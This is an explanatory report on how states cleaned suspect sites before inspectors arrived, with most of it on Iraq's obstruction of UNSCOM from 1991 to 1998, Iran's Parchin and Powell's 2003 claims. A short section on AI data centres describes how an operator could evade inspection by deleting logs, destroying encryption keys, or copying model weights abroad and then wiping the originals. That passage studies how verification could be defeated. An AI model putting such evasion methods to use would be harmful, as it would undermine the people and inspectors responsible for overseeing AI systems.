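# Cleaning suspect sites before inspectors arrive: Iraq, Iran's Parchin and the comparison with AI data centres

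## What is site sanitization, and why does a delay before access matter?

Site sanitization is the removal, destruction or covering of evidence at a place that inspectors have asked, or will probably ask, to see. The term belongs to arms control, where states let outside inspectors check that they are keeping an agreement. On 17 September 1997, for example, a United Nations team arrived at a building in central Baghdad, and Iraqi officials kept it outside for 50 minutes while they waited for a senior representative. During the wait, the inspectors filmed people moving files, burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a nearby river. The commission that had sent the team concluded in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997) that this had "invalidated the inspection itself".

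A state that sanitizes a site knows or expects that inspectors will find it, and relies on having enough time to remove the evidence first. Hiding a site relies on inspectors not knowing where to go, so the remedy is better intelligence. Some practices fall between the two. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who then led the inspections in Iraq, told reporters at a briefing summarised by the United Nations (1996) that Iraq had stored material on trucks, which drove around the country when inspectors came near and returned to their original sites after the team left. This report counts that as sanitization because the inspectors had found the right place but the evidence was gone.

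Calling work at a site "sanitization" is also an accusation. Knocking down a wall is sanitization only if the wall held evidence, and an outsider often cannot tell whether it did. At Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, Iran moved earth and rebuilt roofs from 2012 while inspectors were asking for access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) feared that Iran was removing traces of past experiments. *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, an analysis from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argued that ordinary construction was the likelier explanation for much of the work.

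### Two inspectorates with different powers

The United Nations Special Commission, or UNSCOM, inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991 to 1998. The Security Council created it in April 1991 as part of the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War, and an exchange of letters with Iraq the following month set out its rights. According to the United Nations, UNSCOM could move around Iraq without advance notice, so on paper Iraq would have no warning of an inspection. It could enter any site above or below ground, including several at once. It could also copy any record, interview people, take photographs from the air, and send samples out of the country for analysis.

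The IAEA verifies that states do not use nuclear material for weapons. It handled the nuclear work in Iraq with UNSCOM's help, but elsewhere its powers are much narrower. Its founding statute provides for access "at all times to all places and data", but Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, explains that a state must first consent, usually by concluding a safeguards agreement. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, inspectors on routine visits may go only to certain points in places that hold nuclear material. The agency can ask for a special inspection if the information a state provides is not enough for it to do its job.

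A second, voluntary treaty, the Additional Protocol, widens this to other buildings on nuclear sites and to some locations beyond them. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 of the 182 states with a comprehensive agreement had a protocol in force that year.

### Three sources of delay

Access time runs from when a state learns which place inspectors will visit to when they enter it. It can consist of three delays.

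The agreement itself may require notice before inspectors arrive. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, the Additional Protocol requires the agency to announce most visits at least 24 hours ahead, but two hours is enough for a place on a nuclear site where its inspectors are already carrying out certain other checks. Even inspectors who don't have to give notice give some warning in practice, because people can see them coming. In late September and early October 1997, Iraqi officials stopped three UNSCOM teams on the road, saying the teams were heading for presidential sites.

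A delay at the gate begins when the inspectors arrive. It tends to last minutes or hours and can have an ordinary cause, such as a missing key or an official who has to cross the city. The 50-minute wait in Baghdad was a delay of this sort.

A state may also refuse entry, sometimes for months, while it negotiates terms. From December 1997 UNSCOM sought access to Iraq's presidential compounds, but it gained access only through a new agreement that put senior diplomats on the inspection team, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*. The Parchin dispute had lasted nearly a year when SIPRI wrote about it. Iran wanted each question closed for good once the agreed steps, such as a visit, had taken place, whereas the IAEA wanted to be free to return if new evidence emerged. Even if a state holds such a position sincerely, the evidence inside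 the building is exposed to tampering for just as long.

These delays add up, and they need different remedies. Treaty drafters can shorten the notice period. They can also limit the wait at the gate, but people at the site have to honour that limit. Refusal is a political matter, and a treaty deadline does little when a government has decided to refuse access.

### Removal time

Removal time is how long a state needs to destroy or carry away a given kind of evidence. If removal time is shorter than access time, that evidence disappears unless residues persist or a copy exists elsewhere.

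A freeze is a duty to stop all movement of people, vehicles and papers at a site while inspectors wait to enter, and it reduces the time the state has to remove evidence. If *A* is the access time, *R* the removal time and *F* the part of the access time during which a freeze actually holds, the state has only *A* − *F* to work in, and it can clear the evidence if *R* < *A* − *F*. Suppose that nobody in the Baghdad building knew of the visit before the team appeared. Then *A* was 50 minutes. The rules then in force required Iraq to freeze movement at such a site once the team had arrived, which would have made *F* close to 50 minutes and left almost no time to burn anything. Iraq did not follow the rule, so *F* was zero and the state had the full 50 minutes.

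The rule is rough because removal time depends on how much there is to remove, how many people are available and whether they have rehearsed, and because a state that expects inspectors can begin before anyone names the site. The rule also doesn't settle how much a delay harms an inspection when nothing visible happens. UNSCOM called off the three blocked inspections of autumn 1997 because it judged that the long delay had already "seriously compromised" whatever the teams might then have reported. Inspectors who find an empty room after a long wait can conclude very little from it, and an honest host's defenders can't use it as strong evidence of innocence.

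Of the older kinds of evidence, papers and files take the least time to remove. A few people can burn or carry out a cabinet's contents in under an hour, so a wait at the gate gives them enough time. The inspectors' best hope is then a copy held elsewhere. From October 1996 a Security Council scheme required both Iraq and the exporting country to report shipments of goods with possible weapons uses, and the exporter's report was out of Iraq's reach. But the scheme covered only listed goods, and it could not replace a burnt order or laboratory notebook.

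The time needed to remove movable equipment varies much more. A crate can leave on a truck within an hour. The explosive chamber that Iran allegedly installed at Parchin, a steel vessel for containing the blast from high-explosive tests, would take far longer. SIPRI, which doubted that the chamber existed, put its alleged weight at more than 300 tonnes. Iran could not remove such an object during a brief delay at the gate, though months of negotiation might give it enough time. Destroying equipment on site can also leave substantial evidence. Iraq said it had blown up 85 missiles in 1991 without supervision, and when UNSCOM had laboratories examine the wreckage, it identified engine remains from 83 of them.

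Buildings and soil take longer still to sanitize. Demolishing a hall, removing the rubble and resurfacing the ground requires heavy machines and usually takes weeks. A state has little chance of finishing this with 24 hours' notice or by delaying inspectors at the gate for an afternoon, but refusing them access can give it enough time. However, the work is hard to hide from above, so the state loses some secrecy by destroying the evidence.

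Microscopic traces are the main exception among residues, because removing them may take an indefinite amount of time. Uranium in an explosion burns to a fine oxide powder, which SIPRI expected to last for years, especially indoors. People can scrub a room in a day, but they cannot be sure they have removed all the powder. The IAEA has built a method on this difficulty.

### Sampling, managed access and satellite images

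Environmental sampling means taking swipes, dust or soil and analysing them for traces of nuclear material. The IAEA began using swipes in Iraq in the 1990s, at a nuclear facility that bombing had destroyed. Inspectors could not take their usual samples, so they wiped surviving objects with cotton towels, which picked up uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched. In the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, Stephan Vogt, the head of its sample laboratory, compares a nuclear plant to a kitchen where a speck of dust remains however well someone cleans it.

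Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* describes the modern procedure. Inspectors first swipe their own clothes so that the laboratory can discount anything they brought with them. Then they work in pairs, one handling the used cloths and the other the clean equipment, and wipe surfaces with cotton squares ten centimetres across. The laboratory relabels the samples to hide their origin and screens them for radioactive substances, after which at least two laboratories analyse them in detail. In bulk analysis, which takes three to four weeks per sample, technicians dissolve the whole cloth and measure the amount and average composition of the uranium and plutonium in it. Particle analysis usually takes a few days and measures single grains, which can reveal whether the material has been enriched or been in a reactor, and how old it is, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental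 Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*. The agency can detect nuclear material weighing less than a trillionth of a gram.

Even such a sensitive method has limits. Inspectors still have to reach the right surfaces. All soil contains natural uranium, which can mask a tiny man-made trace, so SIPRI thought swipes from inside a building were far more useful than soil from outside it. The method also detects only nuclear material, so it would find nothing from a test that used explosives but no uranium.

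Managed access is entry under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. A government may have a good reason to keep foreigners away from a cipher room or its leader's bodyguards, and may refuse entry without such limits. The closest equivalent in Iraq was a set of rules for "sensitive sites", which Ekéus established in June 1996 (the date is from *UNSCOM*, a United Nations chronology of the commission's work). When Iraq declared a site sensitive, it had to freeze movement there while inspectors waited for a senior Iraqi official, after which a team of limited size could enter. The rules delayed inspectors, so they worked only if Iraq kept to the freeze. A later revision tried to fix this weakness, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the British inquiry into the Iraq war. Iraq agreed that the chief inspector and one Iraqi escort could enter as soon as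 officials declared a site sensitive, to make sure that nobody moved or burnt anything. Iraq still intended to keep inspectors out of its "most secret rooms".

Commercial satellite imagery lets inspectors watch sites they cannot enter. UNSCOM had to rely on its own aircraft, including a high-flying U-2 that had made some 380 flights by October 1997. Ikonos, the first commercial satellite able to show details smaller than a metre, went into orbit only in September 1999. The IAEA now buys images routinely and counted 1,768 of them for 2023. It uses them to check states' declarations, plan visits and look for undeclared work. The IAEA says it received images of Japan daily after the Fukushima accident in March 2011.

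Satellite images do not slow a clean-up, but they can date it. If a building appears in one image and is gone from the next, it came down between the two, and the state cannot take back the earlier image. Satellites can show diggers, trucks and bare ground, but they cannot show what happens under a roof, such as a fire in a filing room, or why the diggers came.

### Why the question arises for AI

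Proposed international agreements on advanced AI would rely on inspecting data centres, the buildings that house the processors on which companies train and run AI systems. Inspectors might want to know whether an operator had trained a model larger than an agreement allows. Some of the evidence would resemble the older kind, since racks of processors are movable equipment, and cooling plant and power lines are hard to remove unseen. But much of it would be digital, such as logs of what the machines did, training data, and model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model. UNSCOM had already dealt with digital evidence on a small scale when it searched Iraq's presidential compounds for computer data as well as documents.

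An operator can delete a digital log with a command. If the files are encrypted, it can also destroy the key, which leaves the data in place but unreadable, a method called cryptographic erase. Neither method produces smoke or requires removing anything from the building, so an inspector at the gate or a satellite overhead would detect nothing. But digital files are easy to copy, and a duplicate log held by someone else would survive anything done on the site. Easy copying also helps the operator, who can send the model's weights to another country and then wipe the originals without losing the model.

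## How did Iraq use delays to clear sites between 1991 and 1998?

Iraq accepted the ceasefire terms on 6 April 1991, and that month at least one plant, Al-Atheer, began preparing for inspectors. The plant worked on the design and manufacture of a nuclear weapon. A high-level committee told the staff to remove signs of this work, hide papers, alter the site, invent cover stories and hold mock inspections. UNSCOM learned of these orders only in August 1995, from a report on the plant's achievements among papers that Iraq handed over. UNSCOM described the orders in its closing account of Iraqi obstruction, which Türk and van Walsum (1999), in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*, asked the Security Council to circulate. Staff who had rehearsed knew what to remove first, so an hour's delay at such a plant helped Iraq more than an hour's delay at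 an unprepared site.

### Lorries, a car park and a ministry, 1991 and 1992

In 1991 Iraq had calutrons, enrichment machines that use large magnets to separate out the uranium isotope a bomb requires. In late June, Iraqi officials kept an IAEA inspection team away from equipment at a military facility in Abu Ghraib, just west of Baghdad. According to the United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work, inspectors tried between 23 and 28 June to intercept vehicles carrying calutrons, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots in the air to hold them back. The team still photographed undeclared equipment on 28 June, according to an UNSCOM briefing published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies as *Iraq Concealment* (2008).

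Those photographs forced Iraq to act. Iraq later admitted that on 30 June it had formed a committee under Tariq Aziz, later its main negotiator with UNSCOM, to decide what to do about the weapons and material it had held back. On 7 July Iraq declared its nuclear programme, and inspectors later seized the calutrons and supervised their destruction. The committee also decided to destroy other weapons secretly and without records, which caused UNSCOM years of trouble.

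Heavy equipment was hard to hide at short notice because it filled lorries that had to use roads. UNSCOM later reviewed aerial images from 1991 and found that Special Republican Guard vehicles had moved the nuclear equipment. After the shooting, a United Nations mission to Baghdad obtained a promise that inspectors could stop and search moving vehicles.

Between 21 and 30 September 1991, IAEA inspectors found many documents about Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials took some of the papers from them. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, Iraq would not let them leave with it, and they spent four days in the site's car park. The Security Council demanded that Iraq let the inspectors go with all the documents, as the Washington Institute recounts. Iraq gave way after the Council's president threatened enforcement by member states.

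This delay came as the inspectors were leaving, and it gained Iraq very little because the inspectors were guarding the files in the car park. However, they no longer controlled the papers that Iraqi officials had already taken back, which Iraq could still destroy.

UNSCOM had what it considered reliable information that the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad held archives on forbidden weapons. Iraq refused to let inspectors in from 6 to 29 July 1992, even though on the first day the president of the Security Council called the refusal a "material and unacceptable breach" of the ceasefire resolution. When inspectors entered, they gathered evidence that, according to the chronology, was consistent with items having been removed during the wait.

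That wording has to be cautious because the inspectors could see signs that things were missing, but could not tell which papers were gone or whether those papers concerned weapons. Iraq had ample time to clear an archive in 23 days.

### The chicken farm and the search for a hiding system, 1995 and 1996

On 8 August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Twelve days later Iraqi officials led UNSCOM to a chicken farm at Haidar and handed over about 150 crates of documents and material, which they said Kamel had hidden there. The farm's manager told UNSCOM that he had informed the Special Security Organization, one of Iraq's security services, about the boxes ten days before the handover. Aerial images showed that several shipping containers had left the farm shortly before the inspectors arrived.

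Türk and van Walsum reported UNSCOM's finding that the crates of surviving papers held nothing on the production techniques Iraq had mastered and nothing from the Ministry of Defence. UNSCOM concluded that somebody had sorted the collection first. In an account the United Nations published in October 1996, Iraq said instead that the farm had held only part of the hidden papers and that the rest had been burned at another farm west of Baghdad a few days earlier. In either account, Iraq had used the days before the handover to choose what the inspectors would see. But removing only some papers leaves a clue that destroying them all does not, because inspectors who receive thousands of pages can notice which subjects are missing.

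The find changed what UNSCOM looked for. Some organisation must have moved and guarded the collection for four years, and UNSCOM set out to inspect that organisation. It suspected the Special Republican Guard, which also protected the regime, as the Washington Institute points out. Most of the later stand-offs followed from the decision to inspect it.

The first of the new inspections ran from 8 to 18 March 1996. According to the chronology, Iraq held teams outside five sites for up to 17 hours before letting them in. The United Nations' *Security Council Demands 'Immediate, Unconditional, Unrestricted' Access for Special Commission Investigating Iraq* (1996) reports that the Council counted four delays, on 9, 11, 14 and 15 March.

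Aziz, by then deputy prime minister, gave Iraq's side in a letter of 17 March that the United Nations (1996) circulated. He wrote that the team had asked on 8 March to enter the Ministry of Irrigation. After several hours of discussion he settled the terms with Ekéus by telephone, and the inspectors went in. They did not find the missiles, missile components or large boxes of documents he said they had expected.

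Aziz took the empty building as a sign that the suspicion had been wrong, but it could equally have meant that several hours was long enough to clear it. Iraq could certainly have removed boxes of paper in that time, and perhaps components too. A complete missile is much harder to take out of a city ministry unnoticed, so the failure to find one is rather stronger evidence in Iraq's favour than the failure to find papers or components.

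Iraq refused outright to admit inspectors to four of the six sites that UNSCOM chose between 10 and 15 June 1996, citing national security. Reuters' *Iraq Agrees to Grant United Nations Arms Experts Immediate Access* counted five refusals, all at Republican Guard facilities in and around Baghdad. On 12 June the Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution demanding access (United Nations, 1996), but Iraq turned inspectors away again the next day.

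While the teams waited, the U-2 aircraft photographed vehicles and other movement at nearby sites of the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization. UNSCOM judged that this movement was part of the concealment, but it had only images of lorries, not the evidence itself. It ended the mission without entering the four sites.

### The procedure for sensitive sites

Ekéus flew to Baghdad on 19 June to end the crisis. The resulting joint statement committed Iraq to giving immediate access everywhere and UNSCOM to respecting Iraq's "legitimate security concerns". He then issued the special rules for sensitive sites, which he expected to apply to very few places. Iraq said the sensitive sites belonged to the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard, the Special Security Organization and two other security services. These were largely the bodies UNSCOM wanted to investigate.

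The procedure ran as follows:

1. The inspection team arrives, and Iraqi officials declare the site sensitive.
2. Iraq freezes all movement inside the site.
3. The team waits outside until a senior Iraqi official arrives.
4. A small group goes in. In September 1997 it consisted of four inspectors.

UNSCOM gave up its right to enter immediately with its full team, and in return Iraq agreed not to change anything at the site after the team arrived.

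The inspectors could not enforce the freeze. They could watch the gate, photograph the grounds from a helicopter and complain to the UN in New York afterwards, but they could not stop staff inside from burning documents. The staff's superiors had to weigh a letter of protest against what the inspectors might learn if the documents survived.

Iraq could also avoid the procedure by stopping a team before it reached the gate. On 16 July 1996, less than a month after the agreement, Iraqi officials halted a team on the road to a site because the route crossed what they called "presidential areas". They did so again on 18 July, and UNSCOM ended the mission the next day. Aziz attributed the incidents to confusion on both sides and offered to escort a visit himself, and the visit took place on 21 July.

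By then five days had passed since the first attempt. The site turned out to belong to the Special Republican Guard, which used it for transport and communications. Iraqi officials admitted that some vehicle movements nearby could have looked suspicious, but said the lorries had been carrying concrete pillars about the size and shape of Scud missiles. The team asked when the pillars had moved, where they had come from and where they were now. If the inspectors had entered on 16 July, they might have been able to inspect the cargo themselves.

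### The failures of 1997

In June 1997 Iraq refused entry to three more sites, one on the 10th and two on the 12th. Officials told the inspectors they had instructions from the highest authority. One place that Iraq closed to UNSCOM that month was a directorate of the Iraqi Intelligence Service responsible for clandestine operations. UNSCOM got in on 29 September, more than three months later. When questioned, the director said his organisation did only research and analysis and had nothing to do with buying forbidden goods. UNSCOM had information to the contrary, but the visit yielded very little.

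The sensitive-site procedure broke down in mid-September, during a mission that was looking for traces of chemical and biological weapons work at military sites. According to the United Nations report of October 1997, Iraq declared a site sensitive on 13 September but let vehicles keep moving inside it. When an inspector in an UNSCOM helicopter tried to photograph them, an Iraqi officer on board manhandled him. The four inspectors who entered the site found evidence that people had moved documents within it or taken them away. On 15 September Iraq also failed to freeze movement at another site.

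Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus in July, protested to Aziz in writing on 16 September. Aziz replied the next day that the incidents were small and unintended, and that he had given instructions to follow the procedure. Iraq's ambassador in New York called them regrettable and blamed them on logistical problems.

The 50-minute wait in central Baghdad, with its burning papers and ash in the river, happened on the day of that reply. Aziz's instructions may not have reached the building yet, or may never have been meant to. The ambassador's logistical explanation is hard to accept after three failures in five days, the last of them following a formal protest.

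UNSCOM considered the inspection invalid but admitted that it could not know what the papers had contained. The videotape proved only that Iraq had broken the procedure.

Iraq next blocked the road to three supposed presidential sites. By this time UNSCOM suspected that Iraq was applying the procedure only where it suited. On 13 November, Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave the country immediately. Butler withdrew most of the others too, leaving a skeleton staff in Baghdad to look after the premises and equipment. Inspections stopped at every site in Iraq for nine days and resumed on 22 November.

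UNSCOM's members held an emergency session on 21 November 1997. Butler (1997) forwarded their advice in *Letter dated 22 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman*. It included more aerial surveillance, at night if possible. The members also asked him to assess how far the interruption had set back the work. On the central dispute, they could only urge him to seek "greater clarity" with Iraq about how rights of access fitted with Iraq's security, sovereignty and dignity.

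### The presidential sites, 1998

On 17 December 1997, after a visit to Iraq, Butler reported that Iraq would keep inspectors out of all sites it called presidential and sovereign. On 22 January 1998, after another visit, he reported that Aziz still refused access to eight presidential sites.

Kofi Annan, the United Nations secretary-general, then took over the negotiation. He sent surveyors to map the eight sites between 15 and 18 February, flew to Baghdad on the 20th and signed a memorandum of understanding on the 23rd. Iraq promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted" access, but a special group would visit the eight sites, with senior diplomats observing the inspectors. The United Nations completed the detailed procedures on 9 March, and the group entered the first site on 26 March.

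Iraq therefore had at least 31 days' notice, counting from the signature, of exactly where the inspectors were going, and it had no duty to leave the sites as they were in the meantime. Annan (1998), in *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*, sent the Security Council two accounts of the visits, one by Jayantha Dhanapala, the United Nations official who headed the group, and one by Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, who led its team of experts. Duelfer pointed out that the visits were neither a search nor a surprise, and that Iraq had had over a month to make "whatever preparations it desired".

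About 71 inspectors and 20 diplomats visited roughly 1,000 buildings in eight days. Their convoys sometimes stretched for more than a kilometre, and inside the buildings Iraqi escorts often outnumbered inspectors by five to one. The inspectors recorded the location and general purpose of most buildings, took soil samples and spot-checked documents and computers where they found any.

The team found few documents or computers. The sites outside Baghdad had none, and their buildings were largely empty. In the capital, a few government offices still had some documents and computers. Staff had cleared the Republican Palace, including the part that Iraqi officials described as the president's own. The team found no forbidden material, though it had not been looking for any.

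Iraq said it had emptied the buildings because it expected a military strike. The explanation was plausible. American, British and French aircraft had bombed sites in southern Iraq in January 1993, and fear of more bombing would have been a good reason to move files and computers out of the palaces. But the buildings were still empty more than a month after the memorandum had settled the dispute. The inspectors could not tell an honest evacuation from a deliberate clean-up, because both would have left the rooms bare and there was no earlier record of the contents. Duelfer drew no conclusion about weapons from the empty buildings, but wrote that their emptiness made later visits more important.

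Although the sites' contents were missing, Iraq otherwise cooperated fairly well. When officials could not find a key, they were often ready to break down the door, even a steel one. Iraq at first refused to let an UNSCOM helicopter photograph the sites, and Duelfer would not continue without the flights. Iraq appealed to Annan but gave way after he supported UNSCOM. Duelfer was less happy with some of the diplomats, who at times argued Iraq's side against his experts.

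The visits gave UNSCOM a map, agreed boundaries and a precedent for entry. Iraq disputed the precedent almost at once. Duelfer wanted a clause requiring 24 hours' notice of any change to the boundaries, but General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, asked him to leave it out because it would imply a continuing right to visit. Iraq held that the memorandum allowed visits only for a limited period. Iraq also wanted a diplomat present in every building that inspectors entered. The procedures did not require this, and Duelfer warned that it would make surprise inspections difficult because diplomats might first have to travel to Baghdad.

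In July 1998, during an ordinary search of Iraqi Air Force headquarters, UNSCOM inspectors made their last notable find, a document recording the use of "special weapons" in the war with Iran. According to the document, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, so UNSCOM could not say how many remained in 1991. Iraqi officials immediately took the document from the chief inspector and never returned it to UNSCOM. Team members had recorded some of its contents, so UNSCOM still knew of the discrepancy but lacked the original to prove it.

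### Ordinary inspections and Iraq's objections

In the report that describes the burning, UNSCOM also wrote that most inspections in the six months to October 1997 had gone ahead without hindrance. Visiting teams carried out more than 170 site inspections in that period, and monitors based in Iraq carried out more than 700. UNSCOM counted six outright refusals of access. During the monitors' visits, officials sometimes mislaid keys, moved equipment without notice or hid things after a team had arrived, but UNSCOM called the number of such cases relatively small.

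The low overall rate of refusal understates the problem, because refusals were concentrated at the security services and the presidential sites. Most monitoring visits went to factories and laboratories that both sides already knew about, on average four times a year, and Iraq had little reason to obstruct those. UNSCOM argued that it needed access to the sites "which count". It also thought it highly likely that full access would uncover forbidden items, but the searches after the 2003 invasion did not bear this out.

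Iraq had serious reasons for keeping foreigners out of its security services, and UNSCOM itself called the friction at such sites "in some ways understandable". The papers burned on 17 September could as easily have been about the president's movements as about weapons. But Iraq could have observed the freeze and then argued over particular rooms or files. Burning the papers first left it no way to show that they had nothing to do with weapons.

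Iraq complained more sharply about espionage. In September 1996 its foreign minister wrote to the secretary-general that the United States was using UNSCOM to gather military intelligence against Iraq. Ekéus called the charge baseless. In October 1997 Aziz demanded that UNSCOM's Americans leave and that it stop giving "cover" to the U-2, which he called a spy plane. In January 1998 Iraq halted an inspection after one day, saying the team had too many Americans and Britons.

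The complaint rested partly on undisputed facts, since the United States supplied the U-2 and UNSCOM openly used intelligence from governments to choose its sites. Ekéus denied the accusation, but he headed UNSCOM, and press reports in 1999 alleged that the United States had spied through it. At the presidential sites, Iraqi officials objected most to aerial photographs, satellite positioning equipment and detailed sketches of buildings. Inspectors needed all three to know where they had been, but an air force choosing targets would have found them just as useful. A government in that position might refuse access even if it had no weapons to hide, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of a violation.

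The table lists the main incidents in order. Evidence "kept" means whatever inspectors still held or could use afterwards.

| Incident | Delay | Evidence lost | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calutrons near Baghdad, June 1991 | Some days, between 23 and 28 June | None of the calutrons in the end; Iraq drove them away but inspectors later seized them | Photographs and the calutrons |
| Nuclear documents, September 1991 | Four days, on the way out | Documents that Iraqi officials took back | The second set of documents |
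| Ministry of Agriculture, July 1992 | 23 days | Probably archives; contents unknown | Signs of removal |
| Haidar chicken farm, August 1995 | Ten days between the manager's warning and the handover | Several containers; papers on production techniques | About 150 crates |
| Five sites, March 1996 | Up to 17 hours | Unknown | No reported find at the Ministry of Irrigation |
| Republican Guard and other sites, June 1996 | No entry to four of six sites | Unknown | U-2 images of vehicles moving nearby |
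| Special Republican Guard transport site, July 1996 | Five days | Chance to check the lorries' cargo | Iraq's account of concrete pillars |
| Intelligence directorate, 1997 | More than three months | Unknown | The director's denial |
| Two military sites, 13 and 15 September 1997 | Wait under the sensitive-site procedure | Documents, on the 13th | Inspectors' reports of movement |
| Central Baghdad, 17 September 1997 | 50 minutes | Files and burnt papers; contents unknown | Videotape of the burning |
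| Eight presidential sites, 1998 | 31 days from the memorandum; 99 from Butler's report of the refusal | Nearly all documents and computers, if they had been there | Building survey, soil samples and agreed boundaries |
| Air Force headquarters, July 1998 | None before the find | The original document | Inspectors' notes of its figures |

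## Does a cleaned site prove that something was hidden? Iraq in 2002 and 2003

After the invasion of March 2003, searchers could enter Iraqi sites without asking the government and compare what outsiders had inferred from clean-ups with what had been there. They found burnt papers and smashed computers in many places, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Part of the explanation is that Iraq had destroyed weapons in the summer of 1991, along with most of the proof that it had done so.

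### The secret destruction of 1991

Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, at first expected brief sanctions and weak inspections. Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons and hid the rest. An intrusive search in late June 1991, the month of the calutron chase, changed his mind, and in July he ordered Hussein Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission on American intelligence, takes this account from the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led organisation that searched for weapons after the invasion.

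The CIA reached a similar view in *Misreading Intentions*, an internal review from January 2006 that the National Security Archive (2012), a research library in Washington, later obtained. In a passage quoted by Time, the review says Iraq's leaders appear to have "panicked" when inspections were more intrusive than they expected, and decided to destroy much of the undeclared material and the evidence of it.

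Iraq later said it had kept no records of this destruction. Inspectors estimate how many weapons a state may still have by subtracting the number it used and the number it destroyed from the number it made. Iraq could not document how many it had destroyed, and the Air Force document of July 1998 had cast doubt on the number of bombs used against Iran. If Iraq had used or destroyed fewer weapons than it claimed, the difference might still exist.

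Wreckage could fill some of the gap, as it had for nearly all the missiles that Iraq said it had blown up. Liquids were harder to account for, because nobody can measure how much was poured away years earlier. Iraq declared 8,500 litres of anthrax, while UNSCOM estimated that it could have produced 25,000.

American analysts used the gap to estimate the size of Iraq's stockpile. In 1999 they put it at 10 to 100 metric tons of chemical agent. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, raised the figure to at least 100 tons and possibly 500. According to *Case Study*, these figures rested mainly on discrepancies in Iraq's accounts and on what Iraq could have made with its factories and the ingredients it had not accounted for. The agencies acknowledged in the estimate that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile.

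Iraq could produce witnesses and point to disposal sites, but after years of false declarations its statements had little credibility. The CIA's review called its behaviour "cheat and retreat", meaning that Iraq hid things and admitted them only under pressure. Iraq had done much of what the Security Council wanted by destroying the weapons, but because it destroyed them in secret, it lost the means to prove it.

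### Powell's thirty sites

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Its successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), began work there on 27 November 2002 alongside the IAEA. Earlier that month, Security Council resolution 1441 had given Iraq a last chance to disarm.

On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, argued that Iraq had cleared its sites in the weeks before inspectors returned. In *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, Powell (2003) described "house cleaning" at close to 30 places. He said that a lorry stood ready to move missile parts on 10 November 2002, and that on 25 November a convoy appeared at a site linked to biological weapons, and five large lorries and a crane at a missile site. He said the vehicles were gone within days and the sites looked normal again.

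Powell conceded that the United States did not know precisely what Iraq had moved. But he argued that the inspectors already knew about these sites, and that a government anxious to show what it had would not have moved equipment just before inspections.

Powell also played recordings of intercepted conversations. In one, from the day before inspections resumed, an officer worried about a "modified vehicle" and said his unit had evacuated everything. In another, from 30 January, a headquarters officer told a colleague in the field to clear scrap and abandoned areas in case they contained forbidden ammunition, and then to destroy the message. Powell took this as an order to remove evidence.

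The January order could also have been an attempt to cooperate with the inspectors. They had found 12 empty chemical warheads on 16 January, and four days later Iraq promised to search for more. An officer carrying out that promise might well have told units to check their scrapyards. The instruction to destroy the message fits Powell's reading better, though an army used to secrecy might have added it to almost any order about inspections.

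### Taji and Al Musayyib

Powell said that Taji, north of Baghdad, was one of about 65 ammunition depots in Iraq and that the United States knew it had housed chemical weapons. He showed a satellite image of 15 bunkers and called four of them active chemical bunkers, citing a guarded building with equipment for detecting leaks and a decontamination truck nearby. In a second image, from 22 December 2002, the truck and some tents had gone from two of the bunkers, and United Nations vehicles were arriving. The inspectors found nothing in the bunkers, which Powell called "sanitized". He suspected that someone had tipped Iraq off.

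Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNMOVIC, answered in the Council on 14 February. He discussed only one case, a munitions depot with suspected decontamination trucks, a description that matches Taji. He said that Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected inspectors to visit, that the two images were taken several weeks apart, and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. The gap between the images matters because vehicles come and go at any working depot, and a truck that left for ordinary reasons three weeks before the inspectors came would also be missing from the second image.

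After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded with "high confidence" that Iraq had no chemical weapons in its inventory. It did find dozens of old chemical munitions, all made before 1991, and Powell mentioned four chemical shells that Iraq had recently found at Taji. The depot may have held forgotten old munitions, but the group's conclusion makes it unlikely that four bunkers there were in active use for chemical weapons.

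According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), Powell presented photographs from mid-2002 that he said showed chemical weapons being moved at Al Musayyib, south of Baghdad. He said Iraq had then bulldozed the site and removed the topsoil to hide the traces. Blix's reply did not cover this site.

American analysts had relied on several signs at such places, most importantly a distinctive tanker lorry, the "Samarra type", which Iraq had used when moving chemical weapons in the 1980s and during the Gulf War. They inferred from the lorries that Iraq was shipping chemicals. They then inferred from the number of shipments that chemical weapons had already reached the army, and therefore that Iraq must have restarted production. All of these inferences depended on the lorries having no innocent purpose, and the commission thought analysts should have considered that the lorries might be used to carry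 water or fight fires.

The Iraq Survey Group investigated 11 sites with suspected shipments and inspected in depth the two with the strongest signs. It found no chemical munitions at either. The American agency that analyses satellite images then reassessed Al Musayyib, using the group's inspections and interviews with the site's former commanders. The agency now saw "conventional maintenance and logistical activity" there and judged that the grading of the ground could have been routine.

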